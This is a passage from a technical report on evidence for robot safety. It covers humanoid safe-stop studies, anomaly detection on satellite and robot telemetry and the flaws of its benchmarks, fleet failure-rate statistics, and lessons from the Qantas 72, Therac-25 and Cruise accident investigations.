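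A humanoid also can't freeze the moment it receives a stop command. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put it down before it can stand still, and if it slows too abruptly, it may tip over. On the Unitree G1 in the Siemens test cell, stopping took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. The light curtain that detected people, the safety controller and the wireless link added no more than about 0.12 seconds in normal operation, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. In the worst case of 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 metres, and the cell measured only 3 by 1.5 metres.

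A wireless link can also fail, which would make the delay unlimited. To handle this, Ding and colleagues used a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if no valid message arrives within a set time. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The stop also relied on the robot's own balance controller, which has no certified failure rate.

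In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied which states a G1 can stop safely from. They define a state's stoppability as the probability that a fixed stopping controller will bring the robot to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limit. They simulated stops from states recorded on the real robot and trained a network to predict the outcomes.

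On five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the states from which a simulated stop failed and 70.0% of those from which it succeeded. If it triggered a stop whenever it predicted failure, it would intervene in 30% of harmless states and miss 6% of dangerous ones. In a separate simulation with a wider range of high floor friction, the share of dangerous states it identified fell from 89% to 75% because the robot tripped in ways absent from the training data.

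In most of the failed stops, the robot kept its legs still and didn't fall, but its upper body hit something as its arms moved to their default posture. This happened because the stopping controller had no information about the surroundings. The same movement could strike a person standing close to the robot.

Another learned controller, in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), brought a simulated G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. These states were deliberately unlike its training data, but the controller still failed from about 6,500 of them. A proof for a bolted arm can assume the safe state, whereas the best evidence so far that a humanoid will reach it is a success rate.

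### Harmful acts within every limit

A robot can also injure someone without exceeding any limit on speed, torque or position. It could slowly tip a pan of boiling water over a person's hand, or gently give a small child a knife. As Or notes, a barrier function can't determine whether an action is acceptable or whether the site's rules permit it. An engineer could add a limit on how far the pan may tilt, but someone has to anticipate each such hazard, and the robot has to be able to measure it.

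Keep-out zones are also difficult to use because most useful work involves touching things. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses a barrier filter to steer a robot away from places where it has repeatedly failed, but deliberately bypasses the filter while the robot grasps and carries an object. A robot using this method would have no barrier protection while carrying a pan, for example.

Rules about whole actions can cover some of these cases. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that checks whether a robot has permission for an action, monitors the action as it proceeds and requests human approval when the risk is high. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96% of unauthorized actions and rejected no authorized ones.

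In a separate test, the layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, whereas 34% went ahead when the team removed the approval step. No people took part, and the software drew each approval at random. The result therefore shows that the robot waits for approval, but not whether a supervisor would decide correctly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave human judgment to a later study.

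The layer was much weaker once an action had begun. It detected 61% of violations overall, 69% of excessive forces and only 24% of cases in which a person came too close. These figures are weak evidence of how the layer would perform on real robots, because the team set its probability of detecting a violation in each simulated environment.

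## What telemetry from machines in service reveals

Records from machines in service can show, at least in part, how often actuators go wrong in use, which proofs and simulations cannot. The faults in these records are real, and nobody chose when they would happen. But real faults are rare, and owners don't always document them well. Much of the best evidence comes from spacecraft, whose operators are too far away to listen to the motors.

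### Four ways to find an anomaly

An anomaly is a stretch of data that departs from a machine's normal behavior, whether or not a fault caused it. The simplest way to detect one is to set fixed upper and lower limits for each signal. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues reported in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) that this was still the most widely used method in the aerospace industry, partly because it takes little computation and is easy to understand. The method misses any fault that keeps the signal within its limits.

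Other methods compare new data with the machine's past data. A forecasting method predicts the next reading from earlier ones and measures the error. A reconstruction method compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and then restores the original from them, which works badly for patterns absent from its training data. A distance method finds the most similar past stretch and measures how much the new one differs from it.

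Suppose a robot joint repeats a four-step movement, and a log contains its motor current in amperes at each step. In the third cycle, the joint briefly sticks.

| Cycle | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Fixed limits of 1 and 7 amperes trigger no alarm. A basic forecast for each reading is the reading at the same step of the previous cycle. The error is then 0.1 amperes at every step of cycle 2 but 1.2 amperes at step 2 of cycle 3, so a threshold of 0.5 amperes catches the fault.

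The same threshold raises a false alarm one cycle later. The joint has recovered, but the forecast is now the previous, faulty reading, so the error is 1.1 amperes. If the joint had kept sticking and drawn 5.2 amperes again, the error would have been zero, and the alarm would have ended while the fault continued. Comparing every cycle with the same healthy cycle avoids both problems, but that cycle goes out of date when the robot gets a new task.

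Forecasts also tend to miss abrupt but normal changes, so Hundman and colleagues smoothed the errors by averaging each one with those before it. Smoothing can hide a brief fault. If each smoothed error is 70% of the previous one plus 30% of the new error, the error of 1.2 becomes 0.43 and stays below the threshold.

The other two methods would also single out cycle 3. Reconstruction error is usually the average squared difference between the readings x and the restored values x̂ over a window of L readings:

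$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

If the model has learned the pattern 2, 4, 6, 4 and always outputs it, the error is 0.005 for cycle 2 and 0.36 for cycle 3. The distance method treats each cycle as a point with four coordinates. Cycles 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart, while cycle 3 is 1.1 from the nearer of them.

### Two decades of satellite data, and too many alarms

Hundman and colleagues tested a forecasting method on data from NASA's SMAP satellite and its Curiosity rover. They went through incident reports and found 105 anomalies in 82 telemetry channels. For each channel, a separate neural network predicted the next value from past values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. The method's precision, or share of alarms that were real, was 87.5%, and its recall, or share of anomalies detected, was 80%. Discarding alarms whose prediction errors barely stood out from the rest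 had raised precision from 49% and lowered recall from 85%.

These percentages correspond to 84 detected anomalies and 12 false alarms, in about five days of data per channel. At that rate, the roughly 700 channels in the team's pilot system would produce about 20 false alarms a day. The pilot found several real anomalies after it began in October 2017, but Hundman and colleagues called false alarms a major obstacle and wrote that even a couple could deter engineers from using the system. They also acknowledged that their test was too optimistic, because every channel in it contained an anomaly.

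*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger test, with 176 channels and 17.5 years of data from two missions. Engineers and machine-learning experts marked 844 events, of which only 148 were anomalies. Nearly all the others were unusual but expected, such as planned manoeuvres and resets. The benchmark also lowers a method's precision score if it flags a lot of normal time.

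An adapted version of NASA's method had a precision of 0.999 on six channels of the first mission but only 0.050 on the full set. The two test sets contain different numbers of events, which accounts for some of the gap. Kotowski and colleagues explain that each additional channel can produce more false alarms, and that errors spread between connected channels. A humanoid with dozens of actuators and several signals from each would probably have the same problem.

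Results have improved since then. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) used no labeled anomalies for training and retrained its models every month on the previous month's data. It used a reconstruction network for the first mission and a distance-based method for the second.

| Method | Data | Precision | Recall |
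|---|---|---|---|
| NASA forecasting, 2018 | SMAP and Curiosity, 82 channels | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| Adapted NASA forecasting, 2024 | ESA Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 |
| Adapted NASA forecasting, 2024 | ESA Mission 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| Limit at five standard deviations, 2024 | ESA Mission 2, all channels | 0.203 | 0.972 |
| Monthly retraining, 2026 | ESA Mission 1 | 0.852 | 0.408 |
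| Monthly retraining, 2026 | ESA Mission 2 | 0.721 | 0.621 |

The 2026 method missed 59% of the events in Mission 1. It caught more in Mission 2 but also flagged 20% of normal time, nearly five hours a day. The team chose each mission's model type after analyzing that mission's complete data, which an operator would not have in the second month. Other recent results on Mission 2 are much weaker. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), the best method on the full set had a precision of 0.243.

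Training on labeled anomalies helps. The method in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) came third in a public competition on Mission 1, scoring 0.853 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall but weights precision more. The competition counted planned unusual events as anomalies, so a high score doesn't show that a method can tell a fault from a manoeuvre. The score also depended heavily on segment length and features. One version's score fell from 0.89 to 0.24 when the team used longer segments of data and simpler features.

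All of these spacecraft signals are slow compared with a robot's. Hundman and colleagues grouped readings into one-minute windows, and Alcarria and colleagues used one value every 18 or 30 seconds. Their results are more relevant to overheating or gradual wear in a robot than to a 20-millisecond impact.

### Records from factory robots and a humanoid

Few comparable records from working robots are public. The most relevant come from Renault's car plants, which have about 5,000 industrial robots. In *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) studied 21 of these robots for up to three years, including five with confirmed mechanical failures. They used the difference between commanded and measured torque at each of the six joints, stored at only 5 Hz.

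They note that standard change detectors such as CUSUM assume a steady signal, so they raise false alarms whenever a robot switches from one movement to another. Their method treats three successive readings as a point in space and divides that space into a million small cells. While the robot is healthy, the software records which cells the joint's readings fall into. Later, it calculates the share of the last 5,000 readings, about 17 minutes of data, that fall outside those cells. This share should rise gradually as a gear wears.

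The indicator generally rose over time in the robots that failed, with an average rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean an uninterrupted rise. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues evaluated the indicator by this and similar measures of trend, not by how many failures an alarm would have caught. They caution that five failures leave wide uncertainty, and that reprogramming a robot for a new task makes its record of healthy behavior obsolete.

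Other robot datasets have faster signals, but most of their faults happened in laboratories. According to *FactoryNet* (2026), the largest open collection with labeled anomalies combines new recordings from two types of industrial arm with older public datasets and simulated data. One of the older datasets, from *Detecting Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (2021), covers a small arm that drives screws. For *RAPT* (2026), researchers monitored a Unitree G1 humanoid while they pushed it, loaded it, delayed its signals and made its motors fail.

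| Machine | Signals | Sampling rate | Labeled faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Renault factory robots, in service | Torque difference at 6 joints each | 5 Hz | 5 failures |
| Screwdriving arm, laboratory | 125 | 100 Hz | 625 of 2,045 operations |
| Unitree G1, staged faults | Joint and body-motion readings | 50 Hz | 63 of 78 runs |

When researchers stage a fault, they know exactly what went wrong and when. However, four in five of the humanoid's runs contained a fault, far more than in normal service. The 15 healthy runs lasted at most ten minutes each, so even if a monitor raised no false alarms during them, its true rate could be more than one an hour.

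### Were the benchmarks too easy?

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that much of the field's apparent progress was an illusion. They called a problem trivial if one line of basic code could solve it, and found such a line for 316 of the 367 series in a popular benchmark from Yahoo. They considered perhaps a tenth of the NASA examples even mildly challenging, and in about half, the anomaly changed the signal by several orders of magnitude.

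They also criticized wrong labels, recordings in which more than half of the data counted as anomalous, and run-to-failure bias, the tendency of anomalies to come at the end of a recording. The Renault data from failed robots have this bias by design, since each recording stops at the failure. An indicator that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score on three of the five measures that Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues used. Only one measure uses the 16 healthy robots, and their method scored below two others on it. They attribute the highest score on that measure to an indicator that stayed nearly flat whether or not the robot was failing.

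High scores on eight anomaly benchmarks, including NASA's, are no evidence that a monitor can detect faults that appear only in the relationship between signals, such as two joints that each behave normally but no longer move together. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, examined 373 of the longer anomalies in these benchmarks. At their standard settings, they found none that was visible only across channels. Their test is lenient, because a single reading more than three standard deviations from normal in any channel counts as a deviation. In 100 readings from each of 25 healthy channels with Gaussian noise, about seven would count by chance. But in six of the eight benchmarks, at least half of the anomalies showed such deviations for 89% or more of their length, which chance cannot explain.

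Lenient scoring made the results look even better. Under a common protocol called point adjustment, a monitor that flags any single reading in an anomaly gets credit for the whole anomaly. A monitor that flags 1% of readings at random therefore has a 95% chance of getting full credit for an anomaly that lasts 300 readings. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises a monitor's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, from 0.32 to 0.85. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that random scores could reach 0.89.

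Point adjustment gives an alarm on the last reading of a fault as much credit as one on the first. The usual defense is that one alert may be enough for an operator to respond, which is reasonable for a satellite fault that lasts for hours but much less so for a robot arm. Hundman and colleagues also counted any overlap as a detection, so their 80% recall does not measure detection delay.

Researchers have since introduced stricter measures, and Lyu tested whether random detectors could still do well on them. With a single attempt, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of 250 test series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, that share rose to 98% for one of the new measures and about 60% for AUROC. Random detectors mostly still scored poorly on measures based on precision and recall. The policy monitors discussed earlier are less exposed to this problem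 because their tests included many failed runs, whereas each of Lyu's series had one short anomaly.

Kotowski and colleagues designed the ESA benchmark to avoid the four flaws Wu and Keogh identified, and left out a third mission partly because its anomalies were trivial. They accept that some wrong labels are inevitable. Wu and Keogh prefer exactly one anomaly per series, a restriction that *PaAno* (2026) lists among the unrealistic assumptions in existing benchmarks. In *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026) found that reconstruction methods were competitive on a corrected benchmark without point adjustment. Letting the windows of data overlap improved scores by up to 28% on average, so some of the poor results for these methods may have come from how researchers ran them.

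### What a stored record loses

Every method above depends on which data the robot's owner kept. The baseball-playing robot AthenaZero receives 110,000 values every second, which at four bytes each add up to 1.6 gigabytes an hour. Five hundred such robots working 4,000 hours each would accumulate about three petabytes a year, so an owner has good reason to discard most of the data.

Thinning the data can cause aliasing and lose brief events. When a labeled event would have disappeared between two time slots in the thinned ESA data, Alcarria and colleagues copied one of its readings into the next slot. This is sensible in a benchmark, but it relies on labels that experts added after the data was recorded. The logger on a working robot has no such labels when it selects which readings to keep.

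Alcarria and colleagues also filled each slot with the most recent reading, a common practice. In such a log, a motionless joint, a jammed sensor and a lost connection can look identical unless the log includes the time each reading was originally taken.

Comparing two logs is even harder if they come from different computers. Suppose the clocks on a robot's motor controller and its camera computer run at rates that differ by 50 parts per million, which is plausible for ordinary quartz clocks. They would drift apart by 10 milliseconds every 200 seconds and by more than four seconds a day. An investigator may need accuracy to within a few milliseconds to tell whether a torque rise came before or after a contact. The computers would have to synchronize their clocks every minute or so, or both logs would need to contain the same sharp event, such as a tap on the arm, that could be used to align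 them.

Many loggers write to a ring buffer, a block of memory in which new data replace the oldest. At AthenaZero's data rate, a 256-megabyte buffer holds just under ten minutes of data. If the robot keeps running for a quarter of an hour after an injury, the data from the injury will have been overwritten. Switching the robot off at once may also lose the data if the buffer needs power to keep its contents. A fault can also cut a record short. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a joint torque failure shut down the robot, so the analysis that used its internal data covered fewer clips.

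Even a complete log may be of little use to outsiders if the manufacturer controls the format or the server, so a legal duty to keep logs would not by itself be enough. Renault's data are proprietary, so nobody else can check the labels or the choice of robots. ESA published its data but removed the channel names and measurement types, which, as Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge, rules out methods based on physics. If a robot maker did the same, an investigator could not identify each joint's torque signal, and so could not calculate a momentum residual.

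### Event recorders and their triggers

An event recorder keeps full-rate data in a ring buffer and copies the data to permanent storage when something triggers it, such as an emergency stop or a force above a threshold. Saving AthenaZero's commands from ten seconds before the trigger to five seconds after it would take less than seven megabytes. A thousand such events would take up as much storage as about four hours of continuous recording.

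A recorder that saves data only when a trigger fires can miss harmful events. If the trigger is a contact force of 15 newtons, the recorder saves nothing when the arm presses steadily on someone's wrist with 12 newtons. It also misses a seized joint that doesn't stop the robot from finishing its task, and any injury that the person reports an hour later. If the recorder uses the same signal and threshold as the safety monitor, it misses every event that the monitor misses. The saved files then can't show how often the monitor fails, however many the owner collects.

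Recordings made only around alarms leave out normal operation. If a torque spike precedes nine out of ten recorded emergency stops, it may look like the cause, but the same spike could occur a hundred times a day without consequence.

Saving some data at random moments would help with both problems. Fifteen seconds an hour is only 0.4% of the robot's working time, but it is enough to show normal torques and reveal a fault that lasts for days. These samples would almost never catch a single brief impact. A button that lets a bystander save the buffer could catch some of these impacts, if the person noticed the contact and the buffer went back far enough.

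### What a fleet can prove

A large fleet can supply evidence that no laboratory could collect. Suppose that a dangerous failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently from one hour to the next. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If a failure rate λ would give a clean record over T hours with a probability below 5%, the data rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T. Three million hours without a failure therefore support a rate below one per million hours.

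A fleet of 500 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year accumulates two million hours annually, so it would need a year and a half to support the claim. A failure during that period would lengthen the time needed, but the claim could still be supported.

| Failures seen | Hours needed | Time for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 3.1 years |

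The count should include only hours in which the failure could have happened. If the claim is about injuries and people are near the robots 5% of the time, three million working hours without an injury include only 150,000 relevant hours, which support an upper limit of 20 injuries per million relevant hours. A clean record also means little if failures can go unnoticed, and it supports no limit if the detection rate is unknown. If a monitor detects 41% of failures, as the 2026 method did on ESA's first mission, three million hours without a detected failure support an upper limit of about 2.4 failures per million hours.

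The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for machines that wear out. After a year and a half, each robot has worked 6,000 hours, which is too short a time to learn much about a gearbox that tends to crack after 20,000. A defect shared by every robot may appear only in conditions in which the fleet has not operated, such as a colder building or a heavier load.

If a software update changes how the robots move, hours from the old version are not direct evidence about the new one, and the count restarts at zero. With an update every three months, each version accumulates only 500,000 hours, so a record with no failures supports an upper limit of six failures per million hours. With monthly updates, the limit rises to 18 per million.

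The owner might still count the old hours for a part that the update cannot affect, such as a brake that engages when the power fails. This is harder to justify for gears and motors, because a new learned policy may load them differently even if the hardware is unchanged. To support a limit of one failure per million hours using only data from a single three-month version, the company would need 3,000 robots. If those robots were new, none would have worked more than about 1,000 hours by the end of the three months.

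## Accident investigations in which the decisive signal was invisible to people

When a machine injures people badly enough, investigators may spend months or years studying a few seconds of its behavior, and can then explain that failure in much more detail than fleet records usually allow. In three well-documented accidents, involving an airliner, a radiotherapy machine and a driverless car, the people in charge could not perceive the decisive signal or perceived it too late to act. News outlets have reported several incidents with humanoid robots since 2025, but none seems to have led to a comparable public investigation.

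### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing most of the unbelted occupants against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.

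Three units on the aircraft supplied this angle, and the flight computers normally averaged the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers used the last good value for the next 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. A single short spike therefore did no harm, but the computers accepted the first readings after the 1.2 seconds without checking them.

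On this flight, one spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. The unit reported 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. The average came to 26 degrees, so the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which here would have been about 2.3 degrees. Airbus had used the average for this angle because of where the sensors were on the aircraft.

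The second spike lasted between 0.4 and 1 second. Over the two minutes before the nose dropped, the pilots had seen the airspeed and altitude fluctuate on the captain's display. They had also heard brief warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast, and received several caution messages, none of which pointed to the flight controls. The captain pulled back on the control stick immediately, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped again, less steeply, less than three minutes later, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

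The flight data recorder captured some of the spikes, although it stored only one of every 16 angle-of-attack values the unit sent. A second recorder could not represent angles above 45 degrees and would have stored 50.6 degrees as 5.8. Neither recorder could show how long a spike lasted. Airbus estimated the duration by simulating spikes of different lengths until the simulated elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) moved as the real ones had.

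The simulation matched the second drop only when it included at least four spikes in quick succession. This supports Airbus's explanation but doesn't rule out other spike patterns that would have moved the elevators in much the same way. Investigators never found what triggered the fault in the unit.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed the same symptoms. That December, a unit on another Qantas A330 developed the fault. The crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft stayed level. Airbus later rewrote the software without the 1.2-second period and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

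### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The two best-documented accidents happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as the electron mode did, because a metal filter absorbed much of the beam before it reached the patient. The main hazard was that the strong beam might come on without the filter in place.

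On 21 March 1986, the operator in Tyler, who was experienced, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. Computing Cases, a teaching website, explains that the software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss an edit made in that time. The decisive signal was the timing of her keystrokes, but the screen showed her that the settings were verified and the beam was ready.

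When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display also indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

The first burst had probably given the patient 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, about 90 to 140 times the planned dose of 180 rads. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and he felt a second shock. She couldn't see or hear him from the control room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later.

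The display probably showed a low dose because the ion chambers that measured it were saturated. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had the same problem when he later tried to measure an overdose. His chamber read about 800 rads, but after he extended its range, he estimated the dose at more than 4,000.

No log revealed the cause. Engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and the center began using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction while treating another patient, who died within three weeks. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and Hager eventually reproduced the malfunction. An AECL engineer could reproduce it only after Hager explained how quickly to type.

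AECL recalled the machine in 1987 for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the technical analysis.

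Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software had classified a frontal collision as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it drove on instead of making an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the woman it hit had fallen mostly out of view of the car's laser scanner, which could detect only her legs. Brad Templeton, a consultant on driverless cars quoted in EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*, says that a camera on the left side had her legs in view the whole time, but the software failed to identify them.

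The car had already begun to pull over when a three-second video of the collision reached the Cruise employees monitoring the fleet from Arizona, Fortune (2024) reports. The 20 feet of dragging would have taken 1.8 seconds at the car's top speed, or about 3.5 seconds if the car accelerated steadily from rest. Anyone who watched the whole clip and then took half a second to react would have been too late to prevent most of the dragging.

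Exponent used data from the car to reconstruct nearly everything except what the employees in Arizona had seen. Cruise had kept a much better record of what its software detected than of what its supervisors saw. Investigators of a supervised robot would have the same problem unless the owner saved the supervisor's video feed, including a record of its delays, alongside the telemetry.

A good record also has to reach the people who need it. According to Cruise's statement about the investigation, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. On 7 November, Cruise recalled its collision-detection software. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software could make a car pull over after some collisions when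 it should have stayed where it was.

### Robot incidents in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public claims about a humanoid come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, formerly the principal robotic safety engineer at Figure, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025). The complaint alleges that impact tests of the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). It also describes a malfunctioning robot that left a deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

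Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The news reports date from the week of the filing, before any court could have tested the claims.

Even if the force measurement is accurate, its meaning depends on how Figure ran the tests. To judge whether the robot could produce such a force in ordinary use, investigators would need the impact speed, the robot's effective mass, details of the target and the joint commands. The gash is evidence of a hard blow, but investigators can't tell from it whether a bad command, a faulty sensor or a failed motor caused the blow.

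According to DDG's legal summary, the complaint also alleges that the robot narrowly missed an employee and that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If so, outsiders could not use the company's records to find out how often such events occurred.

Less is known about two incidents in China. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) reported in June that a Unitree G1 had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public display. In September, *Гуманоидный робот атаковал инженера во время испытаний в Китае* (Москва 24, 2026) reported that a humanoid had struck out at an engineer during tests. People on social media compared the robot's movements to a Chinese martial art.

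That comparison shows how little investigators can establish about a cause from video. The same kick could come from a pre-programmed routine, a remote operator's mistake, an attempt to regain balance, or a command that arrived late. Each would need a different remedy, and investigators could tell them apart only with reliably timestamped commands and joint measurements.

### What would have prevented the harm

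The table compares four possible remedies. The answers are judgments based on the investigations, since nobody can rerun the accidents.

| Remedy | Qantas 72 | Therac-25 in Tyler | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster human reaction | No, the stick had no effect at first | No for the first burst | Probably not over the video link |
| Better alarm | Yes, there were two minutes to act | Yes for the second burst and the second patient | Only if it had reached the staff sooner |
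| Hard limit | It kept the drop from being worse | Yes | Yes, if the car had been made to stay still |
| Independent sensor | Two others were already working | Yes, if it could block the beam | A camera already had her legs in view |

Faster human reactions would have helped least in these accidents. The captain of Flight 72 reacted before the aircraft could respond, and the Therac-25 shut off its beam after about 0.3 seconds, roughly the time an alert person takes to press a button. In Tyler, slower typing would have reduced the risk.

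The message the Qantas crew needed, that the air data from unit 1 were faulty, appeared 33 minutes after the fault began. By the end of the flight, the system had logged 22 different messages and display warnings, most of them consequences of the same fault. An internal check in the flight computers did not detect a discrepancy until about two seconds after the nose began to drop. The crew in December saw much the same symptoms but acted within half a minute because they had instructions that linked those symptoms to a switch.

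The case for hard limits is strongest with the Therac-25 because its predecessor, the Therac-20, provides something close to a controlled comparison. The Therac-20 had related software faults, but its hardware interlocks blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. Leveson and Turner report that the faults caused no injuries on that machine. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

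Limits can also have drawbacks. On the A330, the two automatic mechanisms that pushed the nose down could together move the elevators by no more than 10 degrees, and near the ground they could not act on such short spikes. The ATSB considers it very unlikely that the fault could have led to a worse outcome. A tighter limit would have made the drop gentler but weakened the protection against a real stall. A driverless car that stays still after every collision may block a fire engine or leave its passengers in fast traffic.

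Better use of the existing sensors would have helped more than adding new ones. Units 2 and 3 on the A330 had the correct angle of attack throughout. Six months before the first Tyler accident, a consultant had recommended an independent check on the position of the Therac-25's turntable, which carried the filter. Canada's radiation regulator also asked AECL for one, but the company did not install it. The check could have prevented the overdoses only if it had blocked the strong beam whenever the filter was out of place.

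Of the remedies on Flight 72, the seat belt depended least on detection. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and people without belts suffered more injuries and worse ones. A belt limits the harm from a sudden drop whatever the cause, much as a lightweight robot arm limits the harm from a collision.

### What case reports cannot show

A single accident can disprove a claim that a failure is impossible. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused a patient's skin injury. Within two months, the accidents in Tyler had shown that the machine could overdose patients. But an accident report can't establish how often a failure occurs, because that requires counting the hours or treatments without a failure.

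The ATSB could estimate a rate for accidents like Flight 72 only because airlines record flight hours. A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours with one such accident, or about 0.4 per ten million hours. The certification guidance allowed at most one failure of this severity per ten million hours, and the ATSB concluded that the aircraft complied. However, by the calculation used earlier for robot fleets, one accident in 28 million hours is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.7 per ten million. The record is therefore consistent with the requirement, but it does not show with 95% confidence that the aircraft met it.

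Even the number of accidents can be uncertain. The Yakima hospital attributed the patient's injury to "cause unknown" until a second overdose there a year later made the staff reconsider. Robot injuries could be overlooked in the same way if a bruise appears hours later or a worker blames their own clumsiness.

Investigators also tend to study failures that hurt somebody. The unit that failed on Flight 72 had produced the same kind of fault on the same aircraft in September 2006. That crew had half an hour of false warnings, but the aircraft flew normally. Maintenance staff found nothing wrong and returned it to service. Only one of the three known occurrences of the fault caused an accident, so someone who read only accident reports would greatly overestimate the danger of each occurrence. They would also miss the earlier chances to find the fault, though the ATSB thinks there were good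 reasons not to investigate further in 2006.

Without an adequate record, people can mistake a plausible explanation for the real one. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, though it could not get the switch to fail in tests. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. AECL modified the switch and the related software, then claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital in Yakima later cited this claim as a reason it had not suspected the machine.

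The best-documented cases come from industries that require or keep good records, and may not be typical of machines without them. Even a thorough report can contain inconsistencies. The ATSB report gives 42 angle-of-attack spikes on the flight data recorder in its text, but the entries in its table add up to 55. The discrepancy does not affect the explanation of the accident, but it would matter to anyone using the count to test a monitor.

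It also matters who pays for an investigation and who controls the evidence. Cruise commissioned both reports on its crash, and Koopman (2024) notes that the published technical report is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm behind the main report also represented GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Leveson and Turner warn that they could not get detailed information about AECL's software development and may have unintentionally filtered the facts.

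Hindsight is the hardest bias to remove. An investigator who knows that the angle of attack mattered can plot that one signal and see the spikes immediately. The pilots had two minutes, a stream of contradictory warnings and no reason to connect any of them with the flight controls. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to switch off the right unit in time. It was also cautious about faulting the designers, noting that several simple checks would have prevented the accident but that their value is clear only "in hindsight".

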